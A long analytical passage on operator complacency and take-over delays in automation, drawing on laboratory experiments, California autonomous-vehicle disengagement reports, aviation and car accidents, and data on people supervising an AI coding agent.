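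### When checking less becomes complacency

Moray and Inagaki (2000) wanted to judge operators by whether they checked as often as they should have, rather than by whether they missed something. They called a well-chosen pattern of checking "eutactic". *Complacency*, an article by the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance, quotes their objection that the word "complacent" blames the operator for failing to detect a signal.

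In the example with one failure an hour, an operator who checks at the best interval can still take up to 7.7 minutes to notice a failure. Before calling her complacent, an investigator would need to know how often failures occur, how much effort a check takes and how much harm a delay causes.

The operator may misjudge the failure rate without being careless. If a system fails once in four hours on average, there is a 37% chance that it will run for four hours without failing. If it fails once an hour, there is still a 5% chance that it will run for three hours without failing. An operator who sees such a three-hour stretch and concludes that failures come once in four hours will check every 15.5 minutes instead of every 7.7. Failures will then last twice as long, but her total cost will be only 25% above the minimum because she makes fewer checks. If the failures harm passengers, they face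 the longer failures without benefiting from the fewer checks.

Manzey and colleagues used Moray and Inagaki's idea to define which gauges a student needed for each diagnosis. In an earlier experiment with 56 students, 42 of whom had an aid, the students looked at fewer and fewer of the gauges that were only useful, but kept looking at about 93.5% of the ones they needed. By this standard, they were working efficiently and were hardly complacent.

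Of the 42 students with the aid, 18 followed its first wrong diagnosis, which came after 18 correct ones over two hours. Only one of the 14 students without an aid misdiagnosed the same fault. Of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had looked at every gauge they needed. They spent no longer on each gauge than usual, while the students who caught the error slowed down once the readings contradicted the aid.

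The experiment with 88 students investigated this further by stopping the simulation immediately after the decision and asking people what they had seen. Of the 11 who followed the wrong advice, six had skipped necessary gauges, and four had looked at everything but could not correctly recall the readings. Three of these four reported a normal nitrogen flow when the gauge had shown a much lower one. Only one of the 11 knew that the readings contradicted the advice.

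Counting looks is an adequate norm only if every look reveals any failure present. If a look reveals a failure only with probability *q*, the average delay rises from *T*/2 to *T*(1/*q* − 1/2). An operator who checks every 7.7 minutes but has only a 50% chance of noticing a failure each time she looks needs 11.6 minutes on average to find it, three times as long as an attentive operator with the same log of mouse clicks or eye movements.

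### Practising with failures

If people handle a second failure so much better than a first, training could include the first one. Parasuraman and Manzey warn in their review that simple practice does not cure complacency, which affects experts as well as beginners. But practice with an aid that never fails only adds to its good record. In Bahner's experiment, 80% of the students who practised with a perfect aid missed its first failure, even though they had been explicitly warned about failures.

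In the two minutes before each fault, students who had practised with two silent failures clicked on gauges 19.1 times per minute, compared with 14.4 for students who had practised with a perfect aid. The difference persisted through the nine faults that the aid handled correctly, which took more than an hour. In the experiment by Manzey and colleagues, participants checked more for two hours after one early error, but took no longer on average to verify a diagnosis. Neither experiment tested people again on a later day, so the effect may not last until the following week.

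The benefit was also limited to the kind of failure practised. Bahner's students who had practised with an aid that stayed silent were no better at catching a wrong diagnosis. Whichever way they had practised, students looked at only about 60% of the gauges relevant to the aid's diagnoses, and 74% of them accepted a wrong one at the end. Bahner and colleagues report that in an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hueper (2006), practice with wrong diagnoses made people verify diagnoses more thoroughly but did not make them monitor more closely when the aid was silent.

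Distrusting only the function that failed is sensible up to a point. An aid that overlooks faults may still correctly diagnose the ones it finds, and a student who distrusted both functions equally would waste effort. But training then has to include every important kind of failure, and Bainbridge conceded that trainers can't include unknown ones.

Bainbridge also worried that artificial failures would reduce operators' trust. The two-hour experiment partly eases that worry, because trust largely recovered after a single error while the extra checking remained. But an operator who sees a staged failure in every shift might reasonably conclude that the system is unreliable and check it more often than its real failures justify. If the trainer tells her which failures are staged, she can leave them out when she estimates the system's reliability and still learn what a failure looks like.

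## Does the pattern appear in real operation?

In real operation, unlike in experiments, failures are unplanned and hardly anyone records how much people trust the system. The largest public record of real take-overs comes from California, where since 2014 companies testing automated cars on public roads have had to report disengagements. A disengagement is a switch from automated to manual driving because the technology failed or the test driver thought it unsafe to continue.

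### California's test drivers

Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, analysed the first reports, which cover September 2014 to November 2015. Seven companies reported a total of 460,097 miles in automated mode, 92% of them driven by Google's cars. Only Google and Mercedes-Benz gave exact reaction times. Other companies wrote entries such as "< 1 sec", which can't be averaged.

| | Google | Mercedes-Benz |
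| --- | --- | --- |
| Timed take-overs after a system failure | 165 | 487 |
| Mean reaction time | 0.83 s | 0.84 s |
| Standard deviation | 0.53 s | 0.90 s |
| Disengagements per 1,000 miles | about 1.1 | about 980 |

These times are less than a third of the 2.72 s average in the meta-analysis of take-over experiments. Much of the difference comes from the drivers' training and working conditions. Companies had formally trained them, and they had orders to take control whenever they felt it necessary. They watched the road constantly and had no distracting task, such as a trivia quiz on a tablet.

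Dixit and colleagues point out that 0.83 s is almost the same as the 0.82 s that Fambro and colleagues (1997) measured for ordinary braking in test cars. But California's rule started the clock when the car alerted the driver to the failure, so the 0.83 s excludes the time a driver needs to notice a problem unaided. That time made up most of the delay in the experiments on silent failures, so the similar figures don't show that supervising a car doesn't slow drivers down.

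If individual take-over times are lognormal, as assumed earlier for simulator drivers, the slowest 5% took longer than about 1.8 s for Google and about 2.4 s for Mercedes-Benz.

The last row of the table is the most relevant to the effect of time since the last failure, though Dixit and colleagues don't use it this way. A Mercedes-Benz test car disengaged about once a mile, and a Google car about once in 900 miles. If long gaps made drivers much slower, Google's drivers should have been slower, but the two means differ by 0.01 s. If the take-overs are treated as independent, the 95% margin on that difference is about ±0.11 s. The companies had different cars, roads and drivers, any of which could have cancelled an effect of the gap. Still, these alert professionals answered alarms about equally fast on average, despite a nearly 900-fold difference in how often the car disengaged.

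Later analyses of the California reports mostly agree on how quickly drivers take over. *Statistical Approaches Used in Studies Evaluating the Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles* (Baş Kaman and Olmuş, 2024) cites work by Banerjee and colleagues that found an average reaction time of 0.85 s across manufacturers, with a long tail. It also cites Wang and Li (2019), who found that drivers could usually take over within half a second on local roads but needed longer on highways when the car had trouble with detection or control. Dixit and colleagues called the distribution of reaction times stable across companies, but they could measure it for only two companies.

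Ordinary drivers do worse, and their first input is a poor measure of how much worse. In the San José simulator experiment whose drivers misremembered braking, 69% of take-overs ended with the car leaving its lane unintentionally (Favaro, Eurich and colleagues, 2019, *Analysis of Disengagements in Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*). All but one of the 40 drivers described their take-over as successful. California's reports recorded when test drivers took control but not how well they drove afterwards.

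### Did trust slow the test drivers down?

Dixit and colleagues found that drivers took over on their own initiative more often when the car disengaged itself more often, which they attributed to lost trust. They also found that reaction times grew as a company's cars covered more miles, which they attributed to growing trust. They did not measure trust, so both conclusions depend on ruling out other explanations.

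The evidence for the first is a correlation of 0.73 between the monthly rates of system-started and driver-started disengagements per mile. Using running totals up to each month raises it to 0.82, but that figure deserves less weight because each total contains all the earlier ones, so the points are far from independent. Only Google and Mercedes-Benz separated the two kinds of disengagement, so both correlations pool two companies with very different rates. If one company's cars had about one disengagement of each kind per 1,000 miles and the other's had about 500, the pooled correlation would be close to 1 because one company has more of both, even if the two kinds were unrelated from month to month within each company. Bad weather, harder routes or a buggy software release would also raise both rates in the same month.

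Google's check of its drivers' decisions to take over does not fit the trust explanation well. Google reported 69 driver-started disengagements, counting only those that safety required. It simulated what would have happened if the drivers had not intervened, and found that 13 cases would have ended in a collision. It classed the other 56 as critical to safety too, for instance because the car had misread a traffic light. Dixit and colleagues cite this as further evidence for the role of trust, but a driver who takes the wheel from a car that is about to hit something is responding to the car's mistake, and even a driver who had trusted the car completely might do the same.

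DEKRA's *Many causes for disengagement from highly automated driving* describes an analysis of the reports from 2014 to 2019 in which system-started disengagements fell as the miles accumulated, while driver-started ones rose slightly. If drivers take over because they have seen the car fail, driver-started disengagements should have fallen too. DEKRA, a vehicle-inspection company, suggests that either confidence stagnated or declined, or drivers had come to know the system's limits better. By contrast, Boggs and colleagues (2020), as summarised by Baş Kaman and Olmuş, used the reports up to 2018 and expected the system to start a slightly larger share of disengagements as it matured, because operators would begin to rely on it in risky situations. The reports are poor evidence about trust, since they have been interpreted as showing falling trust, better knowledge of the system and rising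 trust.

The evidence on reaction times is weaker still. The correlation between reaction time and the company's cumulative miles was 0.161 for Google and 0.122 for Mercedes-Benz, so miles account for 2.6% and 1.5% of the variation (the squares of the correlations). A rise of one standard deviation in miles went with a reaction time 0.09 s longer for Google (0.161 × 0.53) and 0.11 s longer for Mercedes-Benz (0.122 × 0.90). A car at 40 mph travels about two metres in that time.

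Both correlations were statistically significant (p = 0.029 and 0.007), but the test assumes that each take-over is independent evidence. All the take-overs in one month share a single mileage figure, and the reports cover only 15 months. Favarò, Eurich and Rizvi examined take-over times in the California tests from 2014 to 2017, including possible effects of trust and experience. They found no significant correlation for Waymo, formerly Google's project (−0.071), or for Mercedes-Benz (0.2983). Their degrees of freedom imply 23 and 15 data points, so they probably used monthly averages. This is a fairer way to count, but it leaves too few data points to detect a weak correlation reliably. If the true correlation were 0.15, a researcher would need about 350 months of data for an 80% chance of finding it.

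Even a solid correlation would not establish the cause. A company's cumulative miles differ from the four quantities distinguished earlier, such as one driver's time since the last failure or total experience. They only increase, so they will correlate with anything else that changed over those 15 months. The company may have hired new drivers, moved to faster roads or fixed the most obvious faults, leaving the puzzling ones. Drivers may also have grown more trusting. The students in the air traffic control experiments by Griffiths and colleagues at least rated their trust before each failure, but even there the link between trust and delay did not recur.

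### What California stopped counting

Adding later years of data can't settle the question because the reporting requirements changed. Dinges and Durisek (2019) note in *Automated Vehicle Disengagement Reaction Time Compared to Human Brake Reaction Time* that only early versions of the report required companies to state how long the driver took to respond. Their analysis ends with 2017.

The rest of the report remained in use for several more years. Cars with testing permits covered more than 9 million miles in the twelve months to November 2025, according to the California Department of Motor Vehicles' news release *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026). The reports give the mileage and describe where and under what conditions each disengagement happened. They exclude tests on private roads, in simulation or in other states, systems below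 level 3, and all miles driven under a deployment permit, which covers commercial service. The department warns that it did not design the reports for comparing companies.

On 28 April 2026 the California DMV adopted new rules that abolish disengagement reporting (Digital Policy Alert, *California Department of Motor Vehicles adopted autonomous vehicle regulations*). The old reports had to include precautionary and routine interventions, and the department's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that they "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Its *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* also cites overreporting of deactivations that had nothing to do with safety. Companies must now report a test driver's take-over only if it responds to a system failure that prevents the car from reliably doing its part of the driving. They must also report other events, such as hard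 braking and cars that become immobilised.

This makes sense for a regulator that wants to know how reliable the cars are, but it is a loss for research on take-overs, because the interventions drivers make before anything has failed are the ones that might show how much they trust the car. The measures the department listed in its February announcement do not include take-over time.

In any case, reaction times to alerts don't cover the situations that ended in crashes. *Examining accident reports involving autonomous vehicles in California* (Favarò, Nader and colleagues, 2017) covers all 26 collisions that companies reported between September 2014 and March 2017. The system did not disengage itself in any of them. It reacted to the approaching collision in only three, each time by braking, and the driver then took over and chose a different manoeuvre. Most of the collisions were minor bumps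 from behind that the test car did not cause, so they provide little evidence about drivers' skill. But they show that a test driver who responds very well to alarms can still face dangerous situations without one.

### Tempe: an alert 0.2 seconds before impact

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had a test driver, and the road ahead was straight.

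The US National Transportation Safety Board (2019) reconstructed the final seconds in its accident report. The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 s before impact, but the software never identified her as a pedestrian. Its classification switched between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and with each switch it discarded her previous path. It calculated that a collision was imminent 1.2 s before impact. Uber had programmed a one-second pause then to avoid violent braking in response to false alarms, so the driver heard an alert only 0.2 s before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

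Even the average California test driver, who took 0.83 s to respond, would have reacted too late to that alert. This was effectively a silent failure for the driver, and only someone watching the road could have prevented the death. She had been streaming a television show on her phone, had looked away from the road for about a third of the trip, and looked up about a second before impact. The investigators concluded that she would probably have had time to avoid the collision if she had been watching.

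The investigators named the driver's distraction as the probable cause, but they also blamed Uber for doing too little about complacency. Some months earlier, the company had reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one. Drivers then had no colleague to talk to or to see what they were doing, and Uber seldom checked the recordings from the cameras inside the cars. It had also switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving.

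The Tempe crash is the clearest real example of slow detection after a person stops checking. It doesn't show that the safety driver stopped checking because she trusted the car, since nobody asked her to rate her trust before the trip. She may have trusted the car after many uneventful trips, been bored, or looked at her phone as people do in cars with no automation.

### Air France 447: a fast take-over that failed

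On 1 June 2009, Air France flight 447 was cruising over the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure the Airbus A330's airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, an alarm sounded immediately, and the co-pilot at the controls announced almost at once that he had taken over. His take-over time was a second or two by the definition used for cars.

According to the final report of the French investigation bureau BEA (2012), the co-pilot pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed from 35,000 feet to nearly 38,000, losing speed until the wings no longer produced enough lift. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither co-pilot mentioned a stall. The original fault, caused by the blocked probes, lasted less than a minute, but the nose-up inputs continued for most of the descent. The aircraft hit the sea four minutes and 23 seconds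 after the autopilot disconnected, and all 228 people on board died.

The fatal delay was therefore in understanding the situation, which fits experimental findings on people who must regain that understanding after a long period of automation. The report also supports Bainbridge's argument about faded skills, because the co-pilots had no training in flying by hand at high altitude, where the controls respond differently, or in handling unreliable airspeed there.

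Several other factors contributed. The captain had left the cockpit to rest and came back about a minute and a half into the emergency. The flight computers had detected that the airspeed readings disagreed, but no display showed this clearly. When the measured speed became very low, the computers treated it as invalid and the stall warning stopped. The warning started again when the co-pilot lowered the nose, so the correct action seemed to trigger the alarm. Pilots who had flown by hand for the whole journey might also have misread these signals, and we can't tell from a single accident how much better they would have done.

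### The Boeing 737 MAX: what designers assumed

Accident investigators can also compare how designers expected people to respond with how they actually responded. The 737 MAX had a function called MCAS that moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down if a sensor showed the aircraft pitching up too steeply. It relied on one sensor at a time. On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, that sensor gave false readings, and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly. The two crashes killed 346 people.

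The final report of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) states that Boeing assumed pilots would respond correctly to an unwanted activation within four seconds. In a 2012 simulator session, one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond and found the result catastrophic.

| | Time or number of responses |
| --- | --- |
| Response that Boeing assumed | 4 s |
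| Boeing test pilot in a simulator, 2012 | More than 10 s |
| Ethiopian Airlines crew, until they called for the cut-out switches | About 35 s |
| Lion Air crew | Countered MCAS more than 20 times, without using the switches |

The figures for the two airlines come from the Ethiopian and Indonesian investigations. The cut-out switches disconnect the electric motor that moves the tail. Both crews had already opposed MCAS with the trim switches on the control column, so they had noticed a problem and begun to act. They spent the time working out which of many possible faults they had and which action would stop it.

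Boeing's tests had made responding to the failure look easier than it was. The National Transportation Safety Board (2019) found that Boeing had tested pilots by simulating the unwanted movement of the tail, but not the faulty sensor that would cause it. In the real failure, the sensor also set off a stall warning that shook the control column, along with alerts about airspeed and altitude. Each alert had its own checklist. Several symptoms at once are harder to match to a procedure than one, because the pilot has to decide which to believe.

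These accidents are weak evidence for the out-of-the-loop account, because MCAS worked only while the pilots were flying by hand. They are better evidence that people respond late when they don't know what the automation does. Boeing had left MCAS out of the flight manual, and the Lion Air crew had probably never heard of it. The Ethiopian crew knew of it and found the right switches, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the manual trim wheel. When the electric trim later came back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again. Before the Lion Air crash, a repair shop had also miscalibrated the sensor, and the crew that had the same trouble the day before had not fully reported it.

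### Partly automated cars in everyday use

Owners of level 2 cars lack the training of pilots or test drivers, and they meet failures at very different rates. In 2025 AAA, the American motoring association, published tests of five such cars in heavy freeway traffic around Los Angeles. Over 342 miles, evaluators recorded an event they considered notable every 3.2 miles, or every 9.1 minutes, on average. The most common was the car responding badly when another vehicle cut in, and the evaluator usually had to step in. Notable events occurred every 20.1 minutes with systems that let the driver take both hands off the wheel and every 6.7 minutes with systems that required hands on the wheel.

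At these rates, a commuter is reminded on almost every trip that the car can fail. Long runs without a fault, which wear down attention in experiments, are more likely on an open road at a steady speed. The same owner may therefore supervise well in a traffic jam, where mistakes are frequent and happen at low speed, but badly on an empty freeway, where they are rare and happen at high speed. AAA's evaluators knew they were testing the cars, so the results measure how often a driver has to respond, not how fast an owner would.

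In 2024 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, closed an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot after examining 956 crashes. In 211 of them, the front of the car hit another vehicle or an obstacle even though an attentive driver would have had time to react. Among the crashes where NHTSA could establish how long the hazard had been visible, it was visible for at least five seconds in 59, and for ten seconds or more in 19 of those. In simulators, five seconds is more than enough for the average driver to respond. Because the investigation covered only crashes, it left out drivers who took over in time and cannot be used to work out what share of drivers respond late.

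It is unclear whether newer software has changed this. In October 2025 the regulator opened another investigation, covering about 2.9 million Teslas, after reports that the more capable system sold as Full Self-Driving had run red lights and entered the wrong lane. The regulator is examining, among other things, whether drivers had any warning or enough time to intervene. The results of the 2026 simulator experiment on hands-off level 2 driving, described earlier, are consistent with the older crash data.

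Trust seems to grow despite such incidents. In a thesis on an earlier generation of these cars, Dikmen found that Tesla drivers had high trust in the automation and that their trust increased with use. This matches the recovery of trust seen in simulators. However, owners who had lost trust might have stopped using the features or sold the car, leaving the trusting ones to answer the survey.

Drivers on real roads also take over for reasons that an experiment would exclude. Song and Shangguan analysed what people said and did when taking over from "full self-driving" in natural driving. They argue that a take-over depends on the course of action it interrupts and on how the people in the car make sense of it to one another. A driver may grab the wheel because the car is embarrassing her in front of a passenger, but a table of disengagements would count this the same way as a take-over caused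 by lost trust.

### Supervising AI agents

Some people now supervise AI agents that write software. An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by itself, for example by editing files and running commands. In Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, the user can approve each action beforehand or let the agent proceed without asking, and can interrupt it at any time. Researchers can therefore measure how much people leave to the system separately from how often they step in, which is hard to do in a car.

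*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, February 2026) reports that new users approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% among users with around 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the work it does in response to one message), compared with about 5% for users with around ten sessions.

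Anthropic interprets the data to mean that experienced users have moved from checking every step in advance to watching the work and stepping in when it goes wrong. This would explain why they both approve more actions automatically and interrupt more often. The combination is odd on Dixit and colleagues' reasoning, which treats automatic approval as a sign of trust and interruption as a sign of its absence.

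Part of the rise in interruptions could also come from the increase in automatic approval itself, because someone who approves each step can reject a bad one when asked and has less need to interrupt. If users interrupted a fixed share of turns when approval was automatic and never interrupted otherwise, doubling automatic approval from 20% to 40% would double interruptions without any change in vigilance. The actual rise, from 5% to 9%, was slightly smaller. In practice, people who approve each step do sometimes interrupt, so this probably explains only some of the rise.

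Experienced users also differ from new users in ways other than experience, because people who disliked the agent will have stopped using it and those who remained may give it harder work. An interruption isn't always a response to a failure. The most common reason, in about a third of cases, was to add missing technical information or a correction, but people also interrupted because the agent was slow or had already helped enough.

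Other figures look more like the pattern in cars. Among Anthropic's own staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, and the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Stepping in less is reasonable if the agent made fewer mistakes. It would be a problem only if people also began to miss more of the mistakes that remained, which an intervention count doesn't measure. Anthropic's data don't record when errors occurred or which ones nobody caught, so they can't show whether experienced users notice a failure sooner or later than beginners, or whether experienced users check more closely just after one.

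### Are laboratory failures too simple?

The accidents are relevant to a dispute about all the experimental findings. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), Gyrd Skraaning and Greg Jamieson argue that researchers have defined failure too narrowly. In a typical experiment, one function stops or gives a wrong answer while everything around it works normally, and the experimenter knows exactly when this happens. Industrial failures often involve several systems that affect each other, and people may disagree for years about what failed. Their argument extends their earlier objection to relying on laboratory data.

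The 737 MAX strongly supports them. MCAS worked as programmed but acted on a false reading, and Boeing's test failed to predict the pilots' response because it reproduced only one symptom of the failure. A laboratory experiment with a single simple fault could fail to predict responses for the same reason. Air France 447 is similar. The blocked probes were a brief and fairly simple fault, but the crew then had to deal with a disconnected autopilot, missing speed readings and a warning that stopped when the aircraft flew more slowly.

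Christopher Wickens, whose lumberjack analogy is one of the targets, already used the word "fail" broadly enough to include the 737 MAX. That broad definition doesn't answer the objection about the experiments, because most of those behind the analogy used simple faults. His meta-analysis with Onnasch offers a more direct reply, since its few experiments with experts produced results similar to those with students. But those experts also faced simple faults, so the results don't show how experts respond to more complex failures.

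Some real failures are also as simple as those staged in experiments. In Tempe the software failed to recognise one pedestrian and the driver was not looking. An experimenter could reproduce nearly all of that in a simulator, and Victor and colleagues came close on a test track, using a garbage bag. The experiments may transfer quite well to road vehicles, where a driver can usually brake without knowing what has broken. They transfer less well to a cockpit or a control room, where the person has to find the cause before choosing an action.

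The objection also applies more strongly to the findings about trust than to those about response delay. A complicated failure gives people more to diagnose, so it probably wouldn't make them respond faster than a simple one. If so, the experiments have the direction of the effect right but underestimate its size, as Boeing's four seconds suggest. People know which system to blame after a simple error, but after a complicated one they may distrust the sensor, the software, the maintenance crew or the manufacturer. No experiment described here has measured how they divide their distrust among these.
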